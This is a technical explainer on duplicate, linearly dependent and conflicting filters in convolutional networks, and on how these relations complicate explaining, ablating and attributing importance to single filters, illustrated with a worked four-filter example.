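# Redundant and Conflicting Filters in Convolutional Layers, and What They Mean for Explaining One Filter at a Time

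## How a convolutional layer works and how single filters are explained

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, most common in image recognition, that passes its input through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has many filters, which are small sets of learned weights, and applies all of them to the same input. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 96 filters in its first convolutional layer and 256 in its fifth.

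Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks, and they often explain a network one filter at a time, saying for example that one filter detects wheels and another detects beds. But the later layers use the outputs of all the filters together. Two filters in a layer can have almost the same weights, or almost opposite ones. Two filters can also push the network's answer in opposite directions, and a single filter can respond strongly to unrelated things. The words "redundant" and "conflicting" cover several of these situations, but each situation affects the explanation of a single filter differently.

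### What the layer computes

A filter is a set of weights that covers a small window of the input. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, 2016). The window then slides to the next position with the same weights, and the sums form a grid. A colour image has three input channels (red, green and blue), so a filter has a separate grid of weights for each, and the layer adds the three results at each position. The online textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives an example with two input channels, which contribute 37 and 19 at the first position, for a sum of 56.

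To this sum the layer adds a constant, the filter's bias, and then applies a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(s) = max(s, 0). Adapted from the formula in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), the output of filter k at position (i, j) is

y(k, i, j) = ReLU( Σ w(k, c, u, v) · x(c, i+u, j+v) + b(k) )

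where w are the filter's weights, x is the input, b is the bias, and the sum runs over the input channels c and over the rows u and columns v of the window. The grid of these outputs on one image is the filter's feature map. The word "channel" means the output of one filter, considered as one unit of the layer, so a layer with 256 filters has 256 channels.

Terminology varies between papers. Dumoulin and Visin write "kernel" for a filter, and many interpretability papers write "unit" or "neuron" for a channel. Some papers also reduce the feature map to a single number per image. For example, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) averages each map over its positions before labeling channels of the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

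Many networks insert one more step between the weighted sum and the ReLU. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy proposed rescaling the sums so that their distribution stays stable during training:

BN(s) = γ · (s − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Here γ and β are a learned scale and a learned shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A convolutional layer has one γ and one β for each feature map, and during training it computes the mean and variance over all positions of that map in a small batch of images. After training, the mean and variance are fixed, so the step multiplies each value in a map by one constant and adds another. The layer can therefore absorb it into the filter's weights and bias. Batch normalisation also removes the effect of a filter's overall size. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by a positive number multiplies its sums, their mean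 and their standard deviation by the same factor, which leaves the normalised values unchanged except for the small influence of ε. The length of a weight vector therefore carries little information about how strongly the channel acts on later layers, because γ sets that strength separately.

The next convolutional layer repeats the procedure with the feature maps as its input. Each of its filters has a grid of weights for every channel of the layer before, and it adds up what all of them contribute. The simplest case is a window of one position, the 1×1 convolution. Writing a₁, a₂ and so on for the channel outputs at that position, a later unit computes

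z = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ + bias

before its own normalisation and ReLU. The v's are its reading weights, and they can be positive or negative. Training adjusts the filters and the reading weights together, to make the final answer right, and it contains no separate demand that any one channel should mean something. Channels are "optimized to be jointly useful", in the phrase of *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, so what detects an edge may be "some direction in channel space", meaning a particular weighted combination of channels.

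### Describing what a filter responds to

The oldest way to explain a single filter is to plot its weights. A first-layer filter on a colour image has three weights for each pixel of its window, so it can be shown as a small colour image. An edge detector then looks like a light band beside a dark one. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used such plots to find problems in AlexNet. Its first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between, which was one of their reasons for shrinking the window from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels. The method works only for the first layer, because the weights of later filters apply to the previous layer's channels rather than to colours. Each plot depends only on one filter's weights, so it would look the same whatever other filters the layer contained.

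For deeper layers, researchers look at the images that activate a channel most. Zeiler and Fergus ran a validation set through the network and recorded each channel's nine strongest activations and the image patches that produced them. For each one, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and projected the remaining one back to the pixels through a reversed copy of the network, to find which parts of the patch had caused it. The projections showed that one channel in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, although its nine patches seemed to have little in common. The ranking of images depends only on the channel's own values, so any other channel whose values rise and fall together with them has the same top images.

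Feature visualisation constructs a new image instead of searching through existing ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how the activation of a chosen channel would change with each pixel, and adjust the pixels to raise it, typically 2,560 times. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the channel but resembles no natural image, so they shift, scale and rotate the image slightly between steps. They also generate several images at once and reward differences among them. For one channel of the classifier GoogLeNet, a single optimised image suggested that the channel responds to the top of a dog's head, but the varied set included images without eyes and suggested that it responds to fur texture. The procedure maximises the activation of one channel and does not constrain the others in the layer.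 An image that activates the chosen channel may therefore activate fifty others as strongly, and a viewer cannot tell this from the image.

*Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, automated the labelling of channels in words, using images in which people had outlined 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each channel, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions exceed, marks the regions above that level in every image, and compares them with the outlines of each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. A channel counts as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the method labels the channel with the highest-scoring one.

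Later methods dropped the fixed list of concepts. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a concept and an image generator to make five pictures of it. The network under study processes the pictures, and the channel's average activation becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose the next concept. Over ten rounds, the label for one channel changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

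Both procedures analyse each channel separately. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that their method, like earlier ones, analyses one neuron at a time, so the work can run in parallel. Two channels can receive the same label, so Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting distinct concepts rather than labelled channels.

Weight plots, top images, optimised images and labels have a common object. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the term "input-based" for explanations that approximate, in a form people can understand, the function from the network's input to the activation of one unit. The reading weights do not enter into that function. An engineer could replace everything after the layer and every input-based explanation would stay exactly as it was. For the same reason, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points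 out about Network Dissection and optimised images, they leave open whether the channel plays the role of its concept in the network's later computation. (Whether a label even describes the activations correctly is a further matter, with tests of its own.)

### Measuring how much a filter matters

Ablation scores describe a filter by its effect on the network's output. The experimenter disables one channel, runs the network on test images, and records how much performance falls. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, fixed the whole feature map at zero on every image, because fixing it at the channel's average activation damaged performance more. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set the filter's weights and bias to zero instead. The two procedures have the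 same effect in a plain layer but can differ with batch normalisation, because a filter whose weights are all zero still passes on a constant that depends on the stored mean and the learned shift.

An ablation score also depends on which output is measured. Zhou and colleagues removed a channel that responds to beds from the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels dropped by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. In every such measurement, the other channels in the layer keep their usual values. The score therefore depends on those channels and the weights that follow, and the same filter could have a different score if they were different.

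Attribution scores a channel on a particular image without removing anything. A common method multiplies the channel's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a more elaborate score called conductance. It moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the actual image, multiplies the change in the channel's activation at each step by the gradient at that point, and adds up the products. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (2019) sums conductance over the positions of each feature map, so the score for a class splits into one contribution per channel.

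The sign of such a contribution is important, but not every method keeps it. *REACH* (2026), a study of networks that estimate radio channels for vehicles, discards the sign by taking the magnitude of activation times gradient. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) keeps it, so a positive value means that the channel raised the prediction and a negative value means that the channel lowered it. That work also produces two kinds of map for a single channel, both by distributing a score backwards through the network. If the score starts at the output, everything after the channel influences the map. If it starts at the channel's own activation, nothing after the channel influences the map, which therefore belongs with the input-based explanations.

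Like ablation, attribution to an output holds the other channels at their current values. The gradient of a later unit's output with respect to one channel depends on the reading weight on that channel and on whether the later unit is above zero, which the other channels help determine.

### Four filters on two pixels

A very small layer is enough to distinguish the possible relations between filters. Its input is a patch of two neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂. It has four filters, A = (1, −1), B = (−1, 1), C = (2, −2) and D = (1, 1), each followed by a ReLU, with no bias or batch normalisation. Filter A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so it responds when the left pixel is brighter. B responds when the right pixel is brighter, and D responds to total brightness.

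| Filter | Weights | Sum on (3, 1) | Output on (3, 1) | Sum on (1, 3) | Output on (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | (2, −2) | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| D | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The layer thus turns the patch (3, 1) into (2, 0, 4, 4) and the patch (1, 3) into (0, 2, 0, 4).

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two weight vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 to 1. A and C have a similarity of 1, which makes them duplicate filters. C's output is twice A's on every patch, and batch normalisation with equal γ and β would remove even that factor of two. A and B have a similarity of −1, so they are opposite filters. A and D have a similarity of 0 and measure unrelated properties of the patch,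 its contrast and its brightness.

These numbers alone can't determine whether two filters conflict, because a conflict means that their channels push the same later unit in opposite directions on a given input, which also depends on the reading weights. Suppose a later unit gives A the weight 1, C the weight −½ and the others 0. On the patch (3, 1), A contributes 2 and C contributes −2, so two perfect duplicates cancel. If the unit instead gives A and B the weight 1 each, it computes the size of the contrast, which is 2 on both patches, so the opposite filters both contribute to the same result. A and B can't cancel each other on any single patch, whatever their weights, because one of them always outputs zero. Filters whose weight vectors are at right angles can also conflict: a unit with weight 1 on A and −1 on D receives 2 − 4 = −2 from the patch (3, 1).

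## Duplicate and linearly dependent filters

Filters A and C in the four-filter layer have weight vectors that point in exactly the same direction. Trained filters almost never match that closely, so researchers treat two filters as duplicates when the cosine similarity of their weight vectors exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. If the layer has several input channels, each filter's vector contains its weights for every channel at every window position.

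Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors and the bias. The length hardly matters with a ReLU, because doubling a filter's weights and bias only doubles its output, but the bias does matter. Suppose a fifth filter has A's weights and a bias of −3. On the patch (3, 1), A outputs 2 and the fifth filter outputs 0. On (5, 1), they output 4 and 1. Their similarity is 1, but the fifth filter responds only to strong contrast. An exact duplicate must therefore have its weights and bias scaled by the same positive factor. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which repeating weights with different biases helped a CNN.

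*Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks* (RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller, 2017) computes the similarity of every pair of filters in a layer and links each pair above a threshold. Filters connected by a chain of links form one group, or connected component. If no filter has a duplicate, there are as many groups as filters. The chains can also join filters that are not very similar. A threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of 26 degrees between linked filters, so two filters with a common neighbour can be 52 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.62. In the paper's pictures, the filters within a group look the same at strict thresholds, but at 0.8 some groups contain visibly different filters.

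### Why training can leave filters alike

Two filters with the same weights, bias and reading weights receive the same updates in ordinary training, so they stay identical. The update to a filter's weights depends on the error signal at the later units, those units' reading weights on the filter's channel, and the input under the window wherever the ReLU is on. The update to a reading weight is the error signal times the channel's output. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, proved that such filters stay identical under stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches of examples, at any learning rate and batch size. Identical filters can separate if their reading weights differ. For example, if a single later unit reads them with weights 1 and −½, the same error moves the filters' own weights in opposite directions.

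Filters start from random weights and are never identical, so this result does not explain how they become similar. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to noise in the gradients. The closer two filters are, the smaller the random difference between their updates, so the noise changes the distance between them by random percentages. A distance that is equally likely to rise or fall by 50% tends to shrink, because one rise and one fall together leave 75% of it. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch strengthens the effect. The noise can draw filters together even where separating them would lower the training loss. Chen and colleagues report redundant units of this kind in trained deep networks.

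Filters can also cluster without any noise. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) defines condensation as the tendency of units in one layer to form groups with similar outputs. All units in a layer follow the same equations during training. If those equations have fewer stable directions than the layer has units, many units end up in the same direction. Small initial weights strengthen this tendency.

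Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can have the same effect when the initial weights are large. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units. The network fitted its data within about 450 passes, while the units still pointed in scattered directions. By pass 80,000, the units had gathered into tight groups. The network had one input and four training points, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how many duplicates an image classifier contains.

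### How many duplicates trained networks have

The most direct counts are from 2017 and from small networks. RoyChowdhury and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They began with fully connected networks, in which each unit has its own weight for every pixel and does not slide over the image. At a threshold of 0.9, the first layer contained these groups:

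| Units in the layer | Groups without dropout | Groups with dropout of 0.5 | Surplus units without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 | 9% |
| 500 | 277 | 290 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 356 | 368 | 64% |

Ten times as many units thus produced only about four times as many groups. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, slightly reduced the number of duplicates. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that dropout instead encouraged clustering in networks with a tanh nonlinearity. They reason that the units left on at each step must compensate for those switched off, and so come to resemble them. The two results come from different networks and tasks, and dropout's effect on duplication evidently varies.

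RoyChowdhury and colleagues also tracked how similar the weight vectors in the 500-unit layer were during training. At first, most were nearly at right angles to each other. Blocks of similar units appeared during the first sharp drop in the loss, and the units then gradually became more distinct. Xu, Zhang and Zhou likewise describe a few clusters early in training and more later. The duplicates in a finished network may therefore be units that never separated after the early clustering.

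The convolutional network in the 2017 experiments had 100, 500 or 1,000 filters in its first layer and 50 in its second. Near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from the later ones. Widening the first layer did not produce the clear increase in duplicates seen in the fully connected networks. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network rarely developed identical filters because it had fewer parameters and so was less prone to overfitting.

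Later evidence is less reassuring for convolutional layers. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained a CNN with a single convolutional layer of 32 filters on handwritten digits, starting from extremely small weights. By the end of training, the filters had clustered around two opposite directions. They also examined a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Its last convolutional layer showed marked clustering in both weights and outputs, but its first layer did not. These results contradict a general rule that later convolutional layers have no duplicates, though they can't be compared directly with the earlier figures because they are similarity heatmaps, not counts of filters above a threshold.

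### Merging duplicates

Exact duplicates can be merged without changing the network's output. Suppose a later unit reads two channels with weights v₁ and v₂, and the second filter's weights and bias are α times those of the first, with α positive. Writing s for the first filter's sum,

v₁·ReLU(s) + v₂·ReLU(αs) = (v₁ + αv₂)·ReLU(s)

because a ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged. One filter can replace both if every later unit adds up its two reading weights in this way. With tanh the rule is only approximate.

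In the four-filter layer, A's output is always half of C's. Merging A into C adds half of each later unit's weight on A to its weight on C. A unit with a weight of 1 on both channels receives 2 + 4 = 6 on the patch (3, 1). After the merger, it has a weight of 1½ on C alone and still receives 6. The unit from the previous section, with weights of 1 on A and −½ on C, ends up with a weight of −½ + ½ = 0. It never used the contrast between the pixels, although separate descriptions of A and C would suggest that it had two sources of information about that contrast.

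The same rule applies when the next layer is convolutional, except that each later filter adds two grids of reading weights, entry by entry, instead of two single weights. Chen and Xu (2024), in *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, worked this out for a network with two convolutional layers. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) describes a procedure that keeps one randomly chosen filter from each group of similar ones and deletes the others together with their reading weights. Deletion alone changes the output. For example, if the later unit with weights 1 and −½ loses A, it receives −2 from the patch (3, 1) instead of 0.

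In practice, the filters in a group are near-duplicates, so merging them is an approximation. RoyChowdhury and colleagues rescaled each filter to length 1, replaced each group with its average filter, and summed the next layer's weights on the group's outputs. In the fully connected networks, this removed most of the units in a wide layer with little loss of accuracy. In the CNN, almost no filters were similar enough to merge under a strict threshold, and a loose threshold merged filters that differed enough to hurt performance. Deleting the filters with the smallest weights worked as well or better in the CNN.

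A small difference between filters can carry information. For example, A = (1, −1) and a near-duplicate with weights (1, −0.8) have a similarity of 0.99. A later unit with reading weights 5 and −5 computes 5(x₁ − x₂) − 5(x₁ − 0.8x₂) = −x₂ whenever both channels are active. Each filter alone looks like a detector for a brighter left pixel, but the unit uses them together to measure the brightness of the right pixel. If the filters were merged, their reading weights would sum to zero and the measurement would be lost. RoyChowdhury and colleagues saw a milder form of this specialisation as they widened their fully connected networks. A narrow layer might have one detector for brown, while a wide layer might have separate detectors for auburn and chestnut.

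Merging can also be reversed. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) describes copying a unit and dividing its outgoing weight among the copies, which leaves the network's function unchanged as long as the parts add up to the original weight. Suppose A feeds a later unit with weight 1, and we add an exact copy of A. We could give each a weight of ½, or leave A's weight at 1 and give the copy 0. Activation times gradient assigns each channel half the credit in the first network and A all of it in the second, although both networks give the same output for every input.

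An attribution score for one duplicate therefore depends partly on an arbitrary division among the copies. The total for the group does not, so importance is better measured for the whole group. Input-based explanations of exact duplicates remain correct, since "responds when the left pixel is brighter" is true of A and every copy. They mislead only someone who counts ten copies as ten separate pieces of evidence.

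### Linear dependence between activations

A channel with no duplicate is still redundant if a weighted sum of several other channels reproduces its output. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, found that overlap shifts from single duplicates to groups of channels as layers get deeper. To test for linear dependence, researchers put the activations in a table with one column per channel and one row per image position. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. Subtracting the rank from the number of channels gives the number of channels that can be removed and still be reproduced from the rest.

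The four-filter layer gives this table on three patches:

| Patch | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

C is twice A, and A, B and D are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 and one channel is redundant. Without the third patch, D would equal 2A + 2B and the rank would be 2. Linear dependence is therefore always relative to a set of images, and adding a new kind of image can remove it.

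The rank of the weights can also be misleading. B's weights are −1 times A's, and the four weight vectors have rank 2. But the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, and no weighted sum of A, C and D reproduces B's output on all three patches. The weights therefore look more redundant than the activations are. A low rank also doesn't show that a layer has duplicates, as RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out, although having many duplicates does lower the rank.

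In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) measured linear dependence in much larger networks. Exact dependence is rare in real activations, so they relaxed the definition with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of channels that account for most of the variance. If 60 combinations account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 100 channels, they count 40 channels as redundant. A channel that has small outputs or is active on very few images adds little to the variance, so the method may count it as redundant even if no other channel carries its information.

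They distinguished redundant units from prunable ones, whose removal changes the network's outputs little. They estimated prunability by setting random units to zero and finding what share they could remove before 20% of the predicted labels changed. In convolutional layers, they removed single positions of feature maps instead of whole channels, so their prunability figures do not measure how many filters can be removed, although their redundancy figures treat each channel as one unit.

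The experiments varied the width of each network from a quarter to four times its standard size. Hardware limits kept the full Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, at or below its standard width, so for larger sizes they widened just one of its layers. Accuracy did not fall as the networks grew. The following table gives the lowest and highest gain, meaning the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grew on average when the width doubled:

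| Networks | Gain in prunable units | Gain in redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 3.15–3.86 | 1.79–2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, with true or random labels | 1.97–2.69 | 2.21–2.59 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with different regularisation | 2.70–2.93 | 2.17–2.39 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with different initial weights | 2.29–2.81 | 2.25–2.42 |
| Networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data | 2.03–2.14 | 2.08–2.45 |

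A gain of 2 means that the redundant share of the layer stays the same. Casper and colleagues show in their appendix that this is also the expected value for an untrained network. On ImageNet, redundancy therefore grew roughly in step with width, while the number of prunable units grew faster. In the smaller networks, redundancy grew faster than width even when the labels were random and the network could only memorise them, so linear dependence is not a sign that a network has learned something general.

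The gains don't measure how much of a layer is redundant. If 20 of 100 channels are redundant and the gain is 2.2, doubling the width gives 44 redundant channels out of 200. The redundant share rises only from 20% to 22%, and the number of non-redundant channels almost doubles, from 80 to 156. Casper and colleagues also found no consistent relation between a layer's depth and its share of prunable or redundant units.

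They also tested whether width makes single channels harder to interpret. They generated optimised images for eight channels from each of the four blocks of a narrow and a wide ResNet-18, and used the smoothness of the images as a rough measure of interpretability. The narrow network's images were significantly smoother only in the last block. Smoothness is a weak measure of whether a person would describe a channel correctly, so the test provides only weak evidence on the question.

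Removing a filter can change a network's output even when the filter's activations are redundant, as Casper and colleagues prove with a construction. Suppose two identical channels have output u, and a later unit weights them by 5.5 and −4.5. Together they contribute 5.5u − 4.5u = u, the same as one channel with weight 1. Ablating the second channel leaves 5.5u, which is 5.5 times too large, and ablating the first leaves −4.5u, which has the wrong sign. Both channels would appear very important in an ablation study, although merging them into one channel with weight 1 would change nothing. Conversely, a channel that no combination of the others can reproduce is not redundant, but removing it has no effect if every later unit gives it weight 0.

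The construction shows that such a case is possible, but not that it is common. Weight decay discourages it, because the squares of 5.5 and −4.5 sum to 50.5, while two weights of ½ produce the same output with squares that sum to 0.5. The opposite signs also tend to push the two filters apart during training, for the reason given above. Even so, we can't tell from an ablation score alone whether a channel's information is unique, or from a measurement of linear dependence what will happen when the channel is removed.

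### Different filters with similar feature maps

Two filters can also have almost the same feature map even when their weight vectors are orthogonal. Take a one-dimensional image, (1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1), and two filters with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Each filter copies one of the two pixels in its window, so the second map is the first one shifted by one pixel. If the image is padded with enough zeros for both maps to contain all six pixels, the maps have a cosine similarity of 25/28, or about 0.89, because neighbouring pixels have similar values.

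Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the general relation. For filters K₁ and K₂, an input X with full zero padding, and maps F₁ and F₂ before the ReLU,

⟨F₁, F₂⟩ = ‖X‖²·⟨K₁, K₂⟩ + Σ R_X(n)·R_K(n)

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖X‖² is that sum for X with itself. R_X(n) is the overlap of the input with a copy of itself shifted by n pixels, and R_K(n) is the overlap of one filter with the other shifted by n pixels. The sum runs over all nonzero shifts. When the filters are at right angles, the first term is zero but the second need not be, as in the example, where the first term is 0 and the second is 25.

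Counting duplicates by their weights can therefore miss channels that produce nearly the same maps. In the network that Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained on digits, the outputs clustered more clearly than the weights. Two channels with nearly the same maps can have the same top images and receive the same label, such as "vertical edge". That label would be right for both, but an account of exactly where each one responds would have to distinguish them.

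Overlap can also be limited to part of an image. C and D both output 4 on the patch (3, 1), but on (1, 3) C outputs 0 and D outputs 4. *HASTE* (2026) uses such local overlap to speed up trained CNNs. It looks for similar channels in each patch of a layer's input and merges them for that patch only, along with the matching parts of the layer's filters. Two channels might be redundant on sky but not on fur, and an average over whole images would not show this.

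Several training methods try to prevent overlap by adding a penalty to the loss. Rodríguez and colleagues penalize the cosine similarity between filters. They chose to penalize weights rather than activations because correlated weights were still an open problem in many models and the penalty adds little computation. Kahatapitiya and Rodrigo (2019), in *Exploiting the Redundancy in Convolutional Filters for Parameter Reduction*, train a primary set of filters to be linearly independent and then generate a second set as learned weighted sums of the first. They add the second set because the network needs some redundancy to maintain its performance. The second set's weights are linearly dependent on the first set's by design, but its outputs after a ReLU need not be, as A and B illustrate.

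Belmekki and colleagues tested whether making filters orthogonal (placing their weights at right angles) reduces the overlap of their maps. They drew pairs of random one-dimensional filters and random inputs, adjusted the filters until their weights were nearly orthogonal, and repeated this 1,000 times per setting. The similarity of the maps fell in 61% to 92% of the runs, depending on filter length and optimisation method, and rose in the rest, often by a large factor. Orthogonality therefore usually reduced overlap but did not guarantee it, so their conclusion that the two are uncorrelated is stronger than their results support.

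Belmekki and colleagues' alternative penalty adds up the squared overlaps of two filters at every shift, including zero. With full padding, it reduced the similarity of the maps in every run. However, two filters with non-zero weights can't have zero overlap at every shift, because the overlaps are the coefficients of a product of two non-zero polynomials. The penalty can therefore reach zero only if one filter's weights all shrink to zero. The similarity measure is not divided by the size of the maps, so smaller weights lower it even if the two patterns remain just as alike. Some of the reported reduction may come from smaller weights.

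On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small CNN with 64 filters per layer rose from 74.7% to 79.2% when Belmekki and colleagues minimised the penalty before training. Without the penalty, the network needed 512 filters per layer to reach 79.8%. The benefit was smaller with high learning rates or with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, because the filters then moved back towards higher overlap during training. Explaining the filters of such a network separately would still require comparing their feature maps on real images, with each map scaled to the same size.

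## Whether the remaining filters can replace one that is removed

Linear dependence describes a layer's activations while every channel is working. Replaceability is how far the other channels in the layer can make up for one that stops working. It differs from relevance to the task, which is how much information a channel's activation provides about the right answer. A channel that detects wheels is very relevant to recognising cars, but the network may do almost as well without it if three other channels detect the same wheels. A channel that is only loosely related to any class may still be hard to replace if no other channel carries its information.

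### Why single ablations mislead

Suppose a later unit in the four-filter network fires when A + C is at least 2. On the patch (3, 1), A outputs 2 and C outputs 4, so the unit still fires if we remove either one, but not if we remove both. A and C therefore each have an ablation score of zero, even though the unit depends only on them.

Single ablations can also overstate a filter's importance. In an example from Casper and colleagues, two identical channels are read with weights of 5.5 and −4.5, so removing either one does great damage even though their combined weight is only 1. Neither this error nor the opposite one affects input-based explanations.

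Removing channels in every combination would reveal these cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each added channel. A layer of 256 channels has 32,640 pairs alone.

### What early ablation studies concluded

In 2018, researchers disagreed about whether it was worth studying single channels at all, and much of the argument rested on single ablations. Morcos and colleagues asked whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They defined the class selectivity of a channel as

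selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A score of 1 means that the channel is active for one class only. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity and ablation damage had a correlation of −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less harm. Most of this relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues inferred that highly selective channels might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such channels or their optimised images might mislead.

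The threshold example shows a gap in this inference. A selective channel also has a low ablation score if it has a good substitute. The experiment therefore shows only that the network can work with any one selective channel removed, not with all of them removed.

Morcos and colleagues also removed channels cumulatively, in random order, and found that networks trained on random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. They reasoned that training with dropout could lead a network to copy information into a few more channels, just enough to withstand the dropout rate used in training. As this account predicts, their fully connected networks trained on random labels kept their accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate, and soon afterwards accuracy fell steeply. Each of those copies would seem dispensable if it were the only one removed.

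Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a network with 365 classes, losing 23 percentage points on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. They therefore measured the damage to whichever class each ablation hurt most. In the fifth layer of their AlexNet, removing a single channel lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points for more than half of the channels, and by this measure removing more selective channels did more damage. The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, so they repeated the test on random directions, meaning random weighted combinations of the layer's channels. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a channel did.

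They also removed channels in groups, building each group by repeatedly adding the channel whose removal most lowered accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. A class thus depends on a small group of channels, and the accuracy lost by removing any one of them understates how much the class depends on the group.

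Later authors blamed redundancy for some of the disagreement. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes a network's robustness to ablation partly to different units that represent the same features. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that cumulative ablations in other work had suggested that selectivity helps, whereas single ablations had suggested that it doesn't. They add that ablating a trained network can't show whether it needed to learn selective units, so they tested this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the result as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it makes them worse in some cases. This is evidence about what networks need to learn during training, and a network that did learn selective channels may still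 rely on them.

### Sharing the credit among channels

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, takes combinations of channels into account. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of a CNN. If V(S) is the network's performance when only the channels in the set S are working, the value of channel i in a network of n channels is

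φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Switching the channels on one at a time, measuring how much performance rises when channel i is switched on, and averaging that rise over all possible orders gives the same result.

In the threshold example, let V be 1 if the unit fires on the patch (3, 1) and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever of A and C joins first raises V from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½, while B and D have a value of 0. These values correct the misleading zeros that single ablation gives A and C. Ghorbani and Zou prove that this formula is the only one that divides up the whole performance, gives equal credit to interchangeable channels and none to useless ones, and produces values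 that add up when two performance measures are added.

However, A and C can each have a value of ½ even when neither can replace the other. If the unit's threshold is raised to 6, it fires on (3, 1) only when both channels are working. The channel that joins second then gets the credit, so each value is still ½. Single ablation distinguishes the two cases, because removing one channel has no effect at a threshold of 2 but silences the unit at a threshold of 6. The two scores are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

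Credit also depends on the input. On the patch (2, 1), A outputs 1 and C outputs 2. With the threshold at 2, C is sufficient by itself and A isn't, so C's value is 1 and A's is 0, even though their weights point in the same direction.

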